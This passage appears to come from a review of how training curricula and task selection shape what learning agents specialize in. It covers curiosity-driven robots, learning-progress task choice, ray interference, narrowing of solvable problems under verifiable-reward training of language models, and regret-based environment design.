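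Each run with the real robot took hours, so Oudeyer and colleagues recorded several thousand of its actions, built a simulation from them and ran it 200 times. The simulated robot reached a period of reliable biting in every run and a period of reliable bashing in 78 per cent of them. It usually concentrated on biting before bashing. Only 34 per cent of runs followed the complete sequence, in which the robot concentrated first on looking, then bit and bashed aimlessly, and only then did either with the right toy. In one atypical run it concentrated on bashing before biting, and in another it bashed the right toy before concentrating on anything else.

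Another version added a second robot to test whether the same mechanism could lead a learner to communicate, the subject of *Discovering communication* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2006). *How Evolution May Work Through Curiosity-Driven Developmental Process* (Oudeyer and Smith, 2016) describes the setup, in which the learner could bite a toy elephant, bash a hanging toy and make sounds. If it looked at the second robot while making a sound, that robot imitated the sound.

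The learner usually began with disorganized movement, then tried one type of action at a time. Next it directed actions at objects that could not respond to them, such as making sounds at the elephant or trying to bash the other robot, which was out of reach. Finally it learned which action suited which object, typically biting the elephant first, then bashing the hanging toy, then making sounds at the other robot. But some learners with the same mechanism and starting parameters went through stages in the reverse order, or behaved in qualitatively different ways.

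### Attractors and progress niches

An attractor is a state that a system moves toward once it comes close enough, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. The starting points that lead there form its basin of attraction. Oudeyer (2015), in *What do we learn about development from baby robots?*, uses this idea to explain both the usual order of stages and the exceptions. The learner has several attractors, and small accidents can push it from one basin into another. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, traces these accidents to motor commands that do not always have the same result and to physical conditions that vary slightly from run to run. Oudeyer and Smith add that each attractor's pull depends on how much learning progress it offers.

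The marble comparison is limited because the marble stays at the bottom of the bowl, while the robot moves on to other activities. Oudeyer and Smith describe the stages and their order as an attractor "in the space of developmental trajectories", so the system settles into a sequence of stages rather than one permanent activity. The explanation fits the results but still needs a direct test. Researchers could save a learner's state just before it chose between two activities, run copies from that point with a few outcomes changed, and see how often the copies took different routes.

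Oudeyer and colleagues call the situations that attract the robot "progress niches". The learner can currently make the most progress in these situations because they are neither too predictable nor too hard to predict. Whether a situation is a progress niche depends on the environment, the learner's body and learning methods, and what it has already learned. Biting was a progress niche when the robot first tried it, but stopped being one once the robot could predict the result.

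Progress niches differ in important ways from the niches people pick, despite the similar name. A person with a talent for music can pick a musical career that suits them for decades, whereas a progress niche disappears as the agent learns. The robots also began with the same parameters, so their differences arose from chance, not inherited dispositions.

### Impossible tasks, a faulty sensor and a change of order

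CURIOUS compares progress-based choice with random choice in otherwise identical agents. Colas and colleagues gave each agent four achievable tasks and 0, 4 or 7 impossible ones, which involved pushing cubes that moved at random beyond the arm's reach. They ran each condition ten times. Impossible tasks slowed learning, and the advantage of progress-based choice grew with their number. With seven impossible tasks, an agent that always chooses at random spends 7/11 of its practice, or 64 per cent, on them. An agent that chooses at random only 40 per cent of the time, and otherwise by progress, spends 25 per cent on them if it sees no progress there.

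Noise is a problem here too. If success at a task depends on a coin toss, the success rates in two successive windows of 300 tests will differ by about 0.03 on average, and the formula counts every such difference as progress. This hardly matters while the agent is improving quickly at other tasks, but once it has mastered everything it can learn, it could spend most of its practice on the coin toss, apart from the share assigned at random.

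Colas and colleagues then tested recovery from a sensor fault. The agents first learned four tasks: reaching, pushing one cube, lifting that cube, and pushing a second cube. After 237,500 attempts, the researchers shifted the agents' perception of the second cube by 0.05 units, as large as the error the task allowed. The average success rate over the four tasks fell by about a quarter. Agents that chose tasks by learning progress regained 95 per cent of their earlier performance in 43,000 attempts, while agents that chose at random took 78,000. The learning-progress agents' success rate on the affected task had dropped, so they practised it more.

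The agents can also react to forgetting that has no outside cause. In one run, the success rate for lifting fell after about 80,000 attempts while the network was training on other tasks. The fall counted as absolute progress, so the agent returned to lifting. An agent that ignored negative progress would have had to rely on its randomly chosen tasks to return to lifting.

The clearest evidence of divergence comes from five runs that included three impossible tasks. The agents always learned to reach first and push second, but the order of lifting and stacking varied, and some agents learned both at about the same time. Colas and colleagues attribute this to early luck. A few successes at one task raise its measured progress, so the agent practises it more and succeeds more often, as in the worked example. But five runs are a small sample, and all five agents chose tasks by progress. Comparable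 runs with random choice would show how much of the variation comes from choosing by progress rather than from ordinary variation in training.

### When a different order leaves a lasting difference

If both agents eventually learn to lift and to stack, they have learned the same skills by different routes, and neither has specialized. Oudeyer and colleagues make a similar comparison with infants, some of whom crawl before they can sit while others sit first. If a child ends up doing both, we can infer little about the child's later abilities from which came first.

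Choosing tasks by learning progress tends to remove the differences it creates, as a simple learning curve shows. Suppose success improves slowly at first, fastest halfway and slowly again near mastery, so that each attempt adds an amount proportional to c(1 − c), where c is the current success rate. An agent that succeeds 10 per cent of the time at lifting and 5 per cent at stacking gains almost twice as much per attempt from lifting. If it divides its practice in proportion to these gains, lifting gets 65 per cent. Later, when its success rates are 95 per cent for lifting and 50 per cent for stacking, lifting gets only 16 per cent. In the small model of practice from the first section, k is positive early on and becomes negative later, so an early lead grows for a while, but then the agent turns to the task on which it is behind.

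The difference can last if training ends before the agents switch tasks. If the two agents in the table stop after mastering their first choice, one can lift and the other can stack. This may have happened in the Playground Experiment, where 22 per cent of the simulated runs never reached a period of reliable bashing. But those robots might have learned to bash if the runs had been longer, and the measure only detected periods of frequent successful bashing.

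A task that never plateaus could keep an agent practicing it for longer. A success rate cannot rise above 1, so steady improvement must end, but a score with no upper limit, such as points in a game, could keep rising indefinitely. If one task kept adding 4 points per round and another added 1, the first would get four fifths of the practice not assigned at random for as long as those rates lasted. Repeated forgetting could have a similar effect even with success rates, because absolute progress is positive both when the agent loses a skill and when it recovers it.

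Poor estimates of learning progress can also preserve differences between agents. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that their moving averages react slowly, so agents keep practising tasks they have mastered and are slow to switch to tasks that have become learnable. Progress also depends on practice, so a task can look unpromising only because the agent has neglected it.

For example, suppose each attempt at task A brings twice the gain of an attempt at task B. The agent starts with equal practice and a random share ε of 0.2. After the first round, A's share of practice rises to 63 per cent. The agent then makes even more progress on A in the next round, partly because it practised A more, so A's share keeps rising until it settles at about 82 per cent. The random share keeps A from getting all the practice. Without it, a task on which the agent had never made progress would get no practice,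 so the agent could never make progress on it. But with N tasks, the random share guarantees each one only ε/N of the practice, which is tiny when there are thousands of tasks.

Another problem is that learning progress usually tracks an agent's immediate performance, without giving it a chance to adapt to a particular task, as *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) explains. An agent might be getting better at working out an unfamiliar maze within a few tries while still failing on the first, so its immediate success rate would not change. The paper proposes measuring progress after the agent has adapted, but leaves testing this to future work.

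### Predicting progress over thousands of goals

In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that could not practise each goal often enough to measure its progress. The agent, a language model with 248 million parameters, had 25,000 goals in a text-based world called Little-Zoo. Each goal combined an instruction with a set of available objects. Eighty per cent were impossible, for example growing an animal without the water needed to obtain plants. Another 16 per cent involved picking something up, 3.2 per cent growing a plant, 0.7 per cent growing a herbivore, and only 0.1 per cent, or about 25 goals, growing a carnivore. Training lasted 500,000 attempts, an average of 20 per goal.

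MAGELLAN uses a second copy of the language model to predict the agent's chance of success from the wording of a goal. It estimates progress as the absolute difference between the current prediction and that of an older saved version of this copy. The copy learns from recent attempts, and the results for one goal also change its predictions for similar ones, so MAGELLAN can estimate progress on goals that the agent has not practised recently, or at all.

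Gaven and colleagues ran each selection method eight times. Among the methods that did not use expert-defined groups, only MAGELLAN reached a success rate of at least 90 per cent in every category of achievable goal. A method that tracked each goal separately never mastered growing carnivores. A method that used expert groups learned faster than MAGELLAN because all the impossible goals were in one group, which it could easily set aside.

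The agents that tracked each goal separately nearly meet the definition of specialization. They lacked a skill that the same kind of agent could learn under a better selector, although more training might have closed the gap. None of them mastered carnivores, which points to a shared cause in how they chose their goals rather than to chance divergence.

MAGELLAN's estimates were good on average but worse for carnivore goals. On goals that the agent had not seen in training, the average gap between predicted and actual success was 0.11, compared with 0.53 for separate tracking and 0.09 for expert groups. For carnivore goals, MAGELLAN's gap was 0.30. The researchers also replaced all the goals partway through training. When the agent was making progress on some carnivore goals at the time, MAGELLAN generalized to similar new goals, and the agent continued training on those. When the agent was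 making no progress anywhere, MAGELLAN had nothing to generalize from, and the agent found new learnable goals faster with the expert groups.

Even perfect estimates of recent progress cannot distinguish a task almost within reach from an impossible one if the agent has never succeeded at either. Sometimes progress on easier tasks leads the agent to the reachable one without any special mechanism. Oudeyer describes a humanoid robot that could move a distant ball only by using a joystick to control a toy crane, which could push the ball. The robot first made progress in moving its hand and hit the joystick by accident. By practicing with the joystick, it discovered the crane and then the ball, all within a few hours. Random movements would have taken far too long to move the ball even once.

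In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) show that choosing the task with the largest expected improvement is best if all tasks matter equally, practice on one does not immediately affect the others, and practice does not change what the agent can learn later. Real tasks often violate the last two conditions. The joystick, for example, was valuable mainly for what it made possible, which the robot's progress with the joystick alone did not measure.

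Pappalardo and colleagues therefore asked a language model, before training, which goals were likely to help with which others and which skills would show that an agent was ready for a new goal. They combined its answers with measured learning progress and tested this method on 256 goals in Craftax, a game of exploration, survival and crafting. In one test, only one goal counted, such as collecting 64 pieces of wood, but agents could practise the others as preparation. Agents trained with the language model's answers first practised collecting smaller amounts of wood and moved to the full amount as they became reliable. They collected all 64 pieces in 17 per cent of attempts on average, while agents guided by learning progress alone never did. For placing a furnace, the success rates were 79 per cent and zero. Results varied widely among the five runs of each method.

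When all 256 goals counted equally, choosing by learning progress worked better than choosing at random or by intermediate difficulty. How much the language model's advice helped depended on the learner. With it, agents that could use only the game's basic actions learned somewhat faster at first but finished at about the same level. In paired runs, about 94 per cent of the goals achieved under either method were also achieved under the other. For these agents, changing the curriculum mostly affected when they learned things rather than what they could do in the end. These runs compare different selection methods, so they do not show how similar identical agents would be under the same method.

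Agents that could call on skills learned for other goals gained more from the language model's advice. Their average success rate at the end of training was 31.3 per cent with the advice and 25.5 per cent without it, and they had some success on 41.3 per cent of goals instead of 31.6 per cent. An early choice can matter more for such a learner, because each skill may help it learn others. The advice covered how practising one goal helps with another, but not how it can harm other skills.

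## How early strengths can crowd out other skills

When one network is used for several skills, practice on one can damage another, which can narrow an agent even if nothing picks its tasks. Suppose an agent attempts two tasks equally often, and succeeds 30 per cent of the time at the first and 5 per cent at the second. If only successes earn reward, 100 attempts at each task give it 30 rewarded examples of the first and 5 of the second. An on-policy agent learns only from its own attempts, so it learns most about what it can already do. In the small model of practice from the first section, k is zero here, because the agent practises both tasks equally. The stronger task's lead can still grow, because the model assumed that practice is equally useful at every level of skill, and here it is more useful on the stronger task.

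In *Ray Interference* (2019), Schaul, Borsa and colleagues worked out what happens when such an agent also shares some weights between both tasks. The name refers to the ray, a fish that one of their diagrams resembles.

### Two skills and a shared weight

The simplest example has two situations, called contexts, and two actions. The first action earns a reward of 1 in the first context, the second action earns 1 in the second context, and the other combinations earn nothing. The agent's skill in each context, J₁ or J₂, is its probability of choosing the right action there. The policy has one weight for each context and a third, shared weight that makes the first action more likely in both contexts as it increases. Learning the first context raises the shared weight, and learning the second lowers it.

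The gradient of a skill lists how fast the skill would rise with each weight. For the two skills, the gradients are

∇J₁ = J₁(1 − J₁) × (1, 0, 1)

∇J₂ = J₂(1 − J₂) × (0, 1, −1)

Schaul and colleagues measure interference by the cosine of the angle between the two skills' gradients. A cosine of 1 means that both skills need the weights to change in the same direction, 0 means that the changes are unrelated, and −1 means that they are opposite. Here the cosine is −1/(√2 × √2) = −½ at every stage of learning, so the changes the two skills need always partly oppose each other.

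Training follows the sum of the two gradients, which gives each skill's rate of change:

rate of J₁ = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

rate of J₂ = 2J₂²(1 − J₂)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

The first term is what a skill gains from its own practice, and the second is what it loses to the other skill. Both skills lose the same amount, but a weak skill gains very little, because its gain depends on the square of a small number. With skills of 0.30 and 0.05, J(1 − J) is 0.21 for the first and 0.0475 for the second, so

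rate of J₁ = 2 × 0.21² − 0.21 × 0.0475 ≈ 0.078

rate of J₂ = 2 × 0.0475² − 0.21 × 0.0475 ≈ −0.005

In winner-take-all learning, the stronger skill improves while the weaker one gets worse, even though the agent practises both equally. In this example, it occurs whenever J(1 − J) is more than twice as large for one skill as for the other.

If training continues from this point, the weaker skill falls to about 1 per cent and begins to recover only when the stronger one has reached about 98 per cent. The agent's total skill then grows roughly 200 times more slowly than at the start. This period looks like a plateau on a graph of the agent's performance, and an observer could easily mistake it for the end of learning.

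But the agent eventually learns both skills. The equations have only one stable end point, where both skills equal 1. A state with one skill mastered and the other at zero is a saddle point, which learning can approach closely but then leaves. In the terms of the first section, this is ordered progress with a very long wait before the second skill develops, and the agent ends up a specialist only if training stops during that wait.

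The delay before an agent learns its weaker skills can be long enough to matter. When Schaul and colleagues started on-policy runs at low skill, learning in a fifth of them slowed at some point to a rate of 0.00001 or less. This was more likely in runs that began with more uneven skills. With eight contexts and eight actions, a typical run learned about three contexts before its first plateau and most of the others one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. The researchers suggest two reasons for this. The last skills have been losing ground to the others for the longest time, and any step that improves them also disturbs all the skills the agent has already learned, so training on those skills pulls the weights back.

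### What happens without shared weights or self-generated data

Schaul and colleagues show that ray interference needs both negative interference, which comes from the shared weight, and data that the agent generates itself. The table applies their equations to the same starting point, with skills of 0.30 and 0.05.

| How the agent learns | Rate of the stronger skill | Rate of the weaker skill |
|---|---|---|
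| Shared weight, data from its own policy | +0.078 | −0.005 |
| No shared weight, data from its own policy | +0.044 | +0.002 |
| Shared weight, correct action always given | +0.095 | +0.057 |

Without the shared weight, the weaker skill no longer declines, but it still improves about 20 times more slowly than the stronger one. If a teacher supplies the correct action every time, both skills improve at similar rates, even though they still interfere with each other. Learning from uniformly random actions also removes the plateaus. Changing the source of data therefore prevents the decline and removes most of the imbalance. Even acting at random 10 per cent of the time helps, because it gives the agent some useful data on a skill it would otherwise never show.

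Choosing tasks by learning progress could make the problem worse, as Schaul and colleagues point out. In the example, a task picker like the one in CURIOUS would measure absolute progress of 0.078 for the stronger skill and 0.005 for the weaker one. It would give the weaker skill only about 7 per cent of the practice not assigned at random, until the stronger skill levelled off.

Larger systems can behave differently from this example. Practice on one skill can help another, and Schaul and colleagues acknowledge that some agents trained on many tasks show no visible plateaus. They suspect that ray interference explains plateaus in some Atari games, such as *Ms. Pac-Man*, where an agent must learn to eat pellets, avoid ghosts and sometimes chase them, but they did not test this. To test it, they propose training a separate network for each skill, or keeping the training data fixed, and checking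 whether the plateaus go away.

### Winner-take-all learning on mathematics problems

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains language models using automatically checked answers, meets both conditions. One set of weights serves every problem, and the model learns from answers it has written itself. Researchers often judge RLVR by Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers to a problem is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while a large k such as 256 shows which problems the model can solve at all.

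Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The problem list was fixed, so no proposer could have narrowed it. They compared each model with its base model (the version before this training) on four tests. Pass@1 rose in all 12 comparisons, while success over many attempts fell in 10 of them. The table gives the results for Minerva, a test of undergraduate mathematics and science.

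| Model | Measure | Base model | Ordinary RLVR | With the proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Pass@1 | 16.8% | 24.0% | 23.1% |
| | Pass@256 | 70.7% | 65.1% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Pass@1 | 11.6% | 29.4% | 30.4% |
| | Pass@256 | 66.9% | 60.7% | 71.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Pass@1 | 8.3% | 15.8% | 17.0% |
| | Pass@256 | 49.3% | 50.7% | 57.4% |

To look for interference, the researchers collected the base model's answers to the training problems. They measured how each update changed the probability of the answers to problems outside that update's batch. Correct answers became less likely, and the effect grew as training went on. Across pairs of checkpoints, stronger interference went with a larger fall in Pass@128. This is a correlation, but the two-context example would predict it.

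Most of the problems that improved had correct answers that were already likely under the base model, while most of those that got worse had unlikely correct answers. This is because, as in the simple example, the size of an update depends on the probability of the answer, so a rare correct answer has little effect even without interference.

The Qwen models can solve a problem by writing computer code or by reasoning in words. Reasoning in words was initially more accurate on the training problems, and the models used code less and less during training. But code had initially been more accurate on Minerva, a different set of problems, so a preference that suited the training problems left the models somewhat less able on others. This is the closest example so far in this report of training deepening an initial difference, although people chose the training problems.

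Two common safeguards did not stop the narrowing. One limits how much an update can change the probability of an answer, but it does little to limit changes on problems outside the batch. The other penalizes the trained model for moving away from the base model, but the usual form of this penalty barely increases when the trained model stops giving one of the base model's answers.

Nguyen and colleagues' remedy, SELF, trains the model only on problems where its most likely answer is wrong. It also reverses the penalty, so that the model is penalized for losing answers the base model used to give. When models had many attempts at each problem, SELF beat ordinary RLVR in all 12 comparisons and the base model in nine, with similar Pass@1. The comparisons do not separate the effect of choosing harder problems from the effect of the new penalty.

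### Does the training bring any new problems within reach?

Pass@256 can fall because a model loses the ability to solve some problems and gains no new ones, or because it loses more than it gains. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems to find out which happens in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems, going through the list 20 times, with eight answers per problem each time. They then sampled 256 answers to each of 976 problems from three other tests, and counted a problem as within reach if at least one answer was correct.

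By the end of training, the model could reach 38 of the 265 problems that the base model could not. But it could no longer reach 152 of the 711 problems it could reach at the start, so it ended with 114 fewer problems within reach.

Some of these changes are luck. A problem that the model solves once in 400 attempts will produce no correct answer in 256 attempts about half the time. If the model's true success rate has not changed, a single success is as likely to occur before training as after it, but five successes would all occur after training only about 3 per cent of the time. Only three of the 38 gained problems had five or more correct answers after training, while 32 of the 152 lost problems had five or more before it, so the losses are much better established than the gains. The gains have some further support because 68 of the 265 problems were within reach at two or more successive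 checkpoints, although many did not stay within reach.

Yuan and colleagues blame the losses on overtraining, meaning practice that can no longer improve the measure in question. If a model solves a problem one time in eight on average, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or almost exactly 1. More practice on that problem can make the model more reliable but can barely raise that chance. Most of the practice in their run was of this kind. The share of training problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16 to 64 per cent. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, Pass@1 on two of the harder tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

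They also trained separate versions of the model, each on problems with the same number of correct answers out of eight. Training only on problems with no correct answers raised Pass@256 above the base model's on the harder tests, while training on problems with more correct answers lowered it by progressively larger amounts. The model could learn from problems it never solved because this version of the method scored every wrong answer −1, whereas the more common version provides no signal when all eight answers are wrong. The model learned to avoid its usual mistakes, which left more probability for other answers.

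The proposed remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives most weight to problems the model rarely solves and ignores those it solves at least half the time. It matched or slightly beat the base model's Pass@256 on three tests and raised it from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent on the fourth, which has only 30 problems. Its Pass@1 was somewhat lower than the best rival's on each test. Stopping training after five passes also recovered part of the loss in Pass@256. All the results come from one training set, one 7-billion-parameter model and a single run of each method.

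Nguyen and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues agree more than their headlines suggest. Both find that accuracy rises while the range of solvable problems usually shrinks. Both trace this to practice on problems the model can already solve, and both get better results by moving practice to harder ones. The dispute is over whether this kind of training can add anything to what the base model had. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that, without outside exploration, the training can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the base model already contains. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise finds that the training changes which outputs a model gives but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

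This disagreement is partly about words. Suppose the base model would solve a problem once in 10,000 attempts and the trained model solves it once in 50. Yuan and colleagues would probably class the problem as out of reach before training and count the change as a gain. On the other view, the base model could already produce the answer, and training only made it more likely. For specialization, it matters more whether the model can come to solve problems it almost never solved before. The experiment with the hardest problems suggests that it can if those problems get enough of the practice. The narrowing would then depend on how practice is divided among problems, and a different division could reduce it.

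### When one method replaces the others

Narrowing can also happen within a single problem. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove that, in a simplified form of this training, a correct answer that starts out likely is at least as likely to gain probability as a rarer one. They also prove that if this simplified training finds every correct answer, the probability of each rises in proportion to its starting value.

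If training raises the probability of correct answers proportionally, one that starts at 20 per cent might rise to 30 per cent while another rises from 2 to 3 per cent. The ratio stays the same, so proportional gains alone would not eliminate the rarer answer. The greater danger is that training never samples it. An answer with a probability of 2 per cent has about an 85 per cent chance of not appearing in eight attempts, and it then loses probability as the likelier answer gains. Gai and colleagues counter this by giving likely correct answers a smaller reward than unlikely ones, which improved both accuracy and variety in their tests.

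Huang, Xu and Li argue in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) that the same process can end in sudden failure. They group a model's answers to a problem into strategies. Two answers share a strategy if an update that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely, and if both respond in nearly the same way to updates on the other answers. This test uses the product of two gradients, much like Schaul and colleagues' measure of interference. On a set of mathematics problems, the groups matched methods that a person would recognize as different.

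The paper's first theorem states that three common training methods will probably concentrate almost all of the probability on one strategy per problem, as long as the model keeps some accuracy and the learning rate and answer length meet certain conditions. The second states that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to stay accurate over a varied set of problems. If both hold, training eventually removes strategies that the model needs. The second theorem assumes that different problems rarely have the same answer, which is false for a multiple-choice test with four options, such as GPQA. On GPQA, the models could concentrate on one strategy without losing accuracy.

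In experiments by Huang and colleagues, accuracy on a 2026 mathematics competition rose and then dropped abruptly under five versions of the training and in two families of models. Their remedy, Mesh Learning, uses another model to suggest four methods for each problem in advance and adds a penalty when some methods gain probability faster than others. Qwen3-4B scored 56.7 per cent on the competition with Mesh Learning, compared with 43.3 per cent with the best standard method. Adding the suggestions without the penalty left the best score at 43.3 per cent, so the improvement seems to come from keeping the methods in balance.

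This result conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result more directly than the argument over new problems does. Yuan and colleagues saw accuracy level off and stay level through 20 passes, with losses only in what the model could do over many attempts, whereas Huang and colleagues saw accuracy itself collapse. It is unclear how general this sudden drop is, because the two studies used different models, problems and lengths of training, and Huang and colleagues' theory allows for occasional runs that do not collapse. A model that collapses this way has also not become a specialist, since it loses accuracy on the whole test and gains no lasting strength.

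### What could make an early lead permanent

In the two-context example, the agent always regains the neglected skill. An early lead becomes permanent only if something also stops the agent from learning the other skill later, even with time and suitable data.

A network may overfit its first experiences, so that later ones change it less than they should, a problem known as primacy bias. On-policy agents are especially prone to it, because a policy shaped too closely by early data goes on to collect more data of the same kind. A network may also lose plasticity, gradually becoming less able to learn anything new. According to Nguyen and colleagues' review of earlier work, this loss is particularly pronounced in reinforcement learning, where the data keep changing as the agent does. Proposed remedies include resetting some of the weights and training a fresh network to imitate the old one.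 Schaul and colleagues similarly mention that when a network learns tasks strictly one after another, the early tasks can use up its capacity and keep it from reaching its full potential.

A plateau and a loss of plasticity can look the same on a graph, since performance on the neglected skill stays low in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers could train the old network and a fresh one on the same data for that skill. If the fresh network learns it quickly and the old one does not, the old network has lost some of its ability to learn. If both learn it, the earlier problem was a shortage of useful data.

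Past training can also affect how easily a network changes, even when its current skills don't reveal the difference. Takahashi (2026), in *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation*, trained small networks to reconstruct two signals through a bottleneck of two numbers, so that more precision on one signal meant less on the other. Some networks came to favour a signal because they received it more clearly, and others because errors on it counted for more. On average, the two groups ended up equally specialized. Takahashi then trained all the networks to favour the other signal. Within ten updates, 67.5 per cent of the first group had switched, compared with none of the second.

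Most of this difference came from the optimizer, the part of the training program that sets the size of each change to the weights. It keeps a running average of past squared gradients and makes smaller changes where that average is large. When Takahashi erased the optimizer's memory, the gap between the groups after ten updates shrank from about 0.20 to 0.01 on a specialization scale from −1 to 1. Even with the memory intact, the gap was close to zero after 500 updates. So a network's history slowed later changes but did not prevent them. Generative AI designed and ran most of the experiments. The networks were supervised and did not choose their own data, and Takahashi leaves open whether a learner's own choices could sustain such a difference.

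Stronger evidence that early training can have lasting effects comes from a simulated robotic hand. In *Curriculum Is More Influential Than Haptic Information During Reinforcement Learning*, Ojaghi, Mir and colleagues (2024) trained a three-fingered hand to lift and rotate a ball with the palm facing down. Each run had 2,000 ten-second episodes, and the reward could change halfway through. They compared five orders of reward, with 60 runs of each, and repeated them with and without fingertip touch sensors.

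| First 1,000 episodes | Last 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| Lifting | Lifting and rotating |
| Rotating | Lifting and rotating |
| Lifting and rotating | Lifting and rotating |
| Lifting and rotating | Rotating |
| Lifting and rotating | Lifting |

The final mix of lifting and rotating differed considerably between the orders, and the order mattered more than the sense of touch. Some of the difference is to be expected for the last two orders, because the hand was earning different rewards when training ended. The first three orders all ended with the same reward, so they are a better test of early experience. Hands that practised a single skill first were less efficient at learning the other one later. In the clearest case, hands with touch sensors that began with rotating alone learned little or nothing about lifting in the second half of training. Most learning happened in the first 250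 episodes after each change of reward, so these hands had stopped improving long before training ended.

In most cases, though, the hands responded to the new reward and retained some of the skill that no longer earned reward. Ojaghi and colleagues compare the process to the development of cells, which start out able to become many types, but note that the hands' development was not strictly irreversible. They also suspect the network was running out of capacity, because hands rewarded for both skills throughout hardly improved in the second half. A larger network might therefore have reduced the effect of order.

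The experiment only partly meets the definition of a true analogue to niche-picking. Early practice on one skill left a difference that 1,000 episodes of balanced reward did not always remove. But the researchers chose which skill came first, so the hand's own strengths did not influence what it practised.

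## Automatic designers that choose training environments

Ojaghi and colleagues themselves chose what their robotic hands would practise first. An automatic environment designer makes such choices based on the agent's results, and can also build the situations in which the agent practises. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) named this approach unsupervised environment design. Developers supply an environment with some settings left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and a program chooses those settings to suit the agent's current policy. Each complete choice of settings is called a level.

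Random choices rarely produce anything like a maze, because scattered blocks seldom line up into walls. A designer that earns reward when the agent fails has the opposite fault. It learns to wall off the goal, since an impossible level guarantees a low score. Dennis and colleagues reward the designer for regret instead:

regret on a level = return of the best policy on that level − return of the agent's policy

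The return is the total reward from an attempt. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the agent succeeds 20 per cent of the time in a solvable maze. Its regret there is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. In a maze it has mastered, regret is 1 − 1 = 0, and in an impossible maze it is 0 − 0 = 0. The designer therefore gains nothing from choosing either kind of maze.

Selecting for regret should work against specialization. The designer selects the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result, which makes k negative in the small model of practice. Dennis and colleagues prove a related guarantee for an equilibrium, a point at which neither the designer nor the agent can do better by changing its behaviour alone. At an equilibrium, no policy has a lower maximum regret across levels than the agent's. If success always gives clearly more reward than failure and one policy could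 solve every solvable level, the agent solves them all. But training may never reach an equilibrium, and calculating regret requires the best policy for each level, which developers usually don't have.

### PAIRED, level replay and ACCEL

Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED, estimates regret by training a second agent, the antagonist, alongside the main agent, the protagonist. Both attempt each level several times, and the estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The designer and the antagonist both receive this estimate as their reward. If faster solutions earn higher returns, the antagonist might score 0.9 in a short maze and 0.6 in a long one. When the protagonist fails both, the designer gets more reward for the short maze. This gives the designer an incentive to start with the easiest levels that the protagonist fails and to look for harder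 ones as the protagonist improves.

The mazes became more complex during training. On two difficult mazes designed by people, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40 and 18 per cent of trials. Agents whose designer minimized their reward reached it in 10 and 0 per cent, and agents trained on random levels never reached it.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) found that in a car-racing game, PAIRED's designer exploited the antagonist's particular strengths over the protagonist. The tracks gradually became simpler, and the protagonist ended up driving badly even on simple ones. PAIRED's estimate measured how far the protagonist lagged behind the antagonist, which can differ greatly from how far it lagged behind the best possible driver.

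Prioritized level replay (PLR) chooses levels without a trained designer. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) describes a program that records the levels the agent has already met and picks some to replay. The agent's value function predicts how much reward is still to come, and PLR scores each level by the average size of that function's errors in the latest attempt. The errors are small on levels the agent always solves or always fails, because the reward there is easy to predict. They should be largest on levels at the limit of the agent's ability.

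PLR then ranks the levels by score. In the version that Jiang and colleagues used for Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels, the top-ranked level gets about 90 per cent of replays. Most of the rest go to levels the agent has not visited for a long time. The curriculum can still be broad if practice lowers a level's score, so that another level takes its place. Jiang and colleagues warn that replay could otherwise collapse to a limited set of levels, and PLR improved results only when it reserved some practice for neglected levels.

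Agents trained with PLR on 200 levels of each game scored on average 28 per cent higher on unseen levels than agents that chose training levels uniformly at random. The gain was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. A method that chose levels by the slope of recent scores, a form of learning progress, gained only 3 per cent.

The 2021 paper gave PLR a guarantee like PAIRED's by making two changes. The agent learned only from replayed levels and played new random ones only to score them. The score also became an estimate of regret, for which Jiang and colleagues proposed two formulas. Positive value loss averages the errors in which the outcome was better than the value function predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the value function's current prediction from the highest return the agent has earned on the level. With a best return of 0.9 and a prediction of 0.3, the estimate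 is 0.6.

If the agent has never reached the goal, its best return is zero and so is the estimate, even when the level is solvable. Like learning progress, this formula cannot be used to tell a level just out of reach from an impossible one. The revised method's agents still drove significantly better than the original's on 20 tracks copied from Formula One circuits, with half as many updates.

PLR can only choose among the levels its generator produces, and a random generator seldom produces a hard but solvable level in a large environment. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents ACCEL, which makes small random changes to levels with high estimated regret and keeps the changed levels whose estimated regret is also high. Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL produced mazes with more blocks and longer solutions than the other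 methods did. The method works if a small change to a level usually changes its regret only a little.

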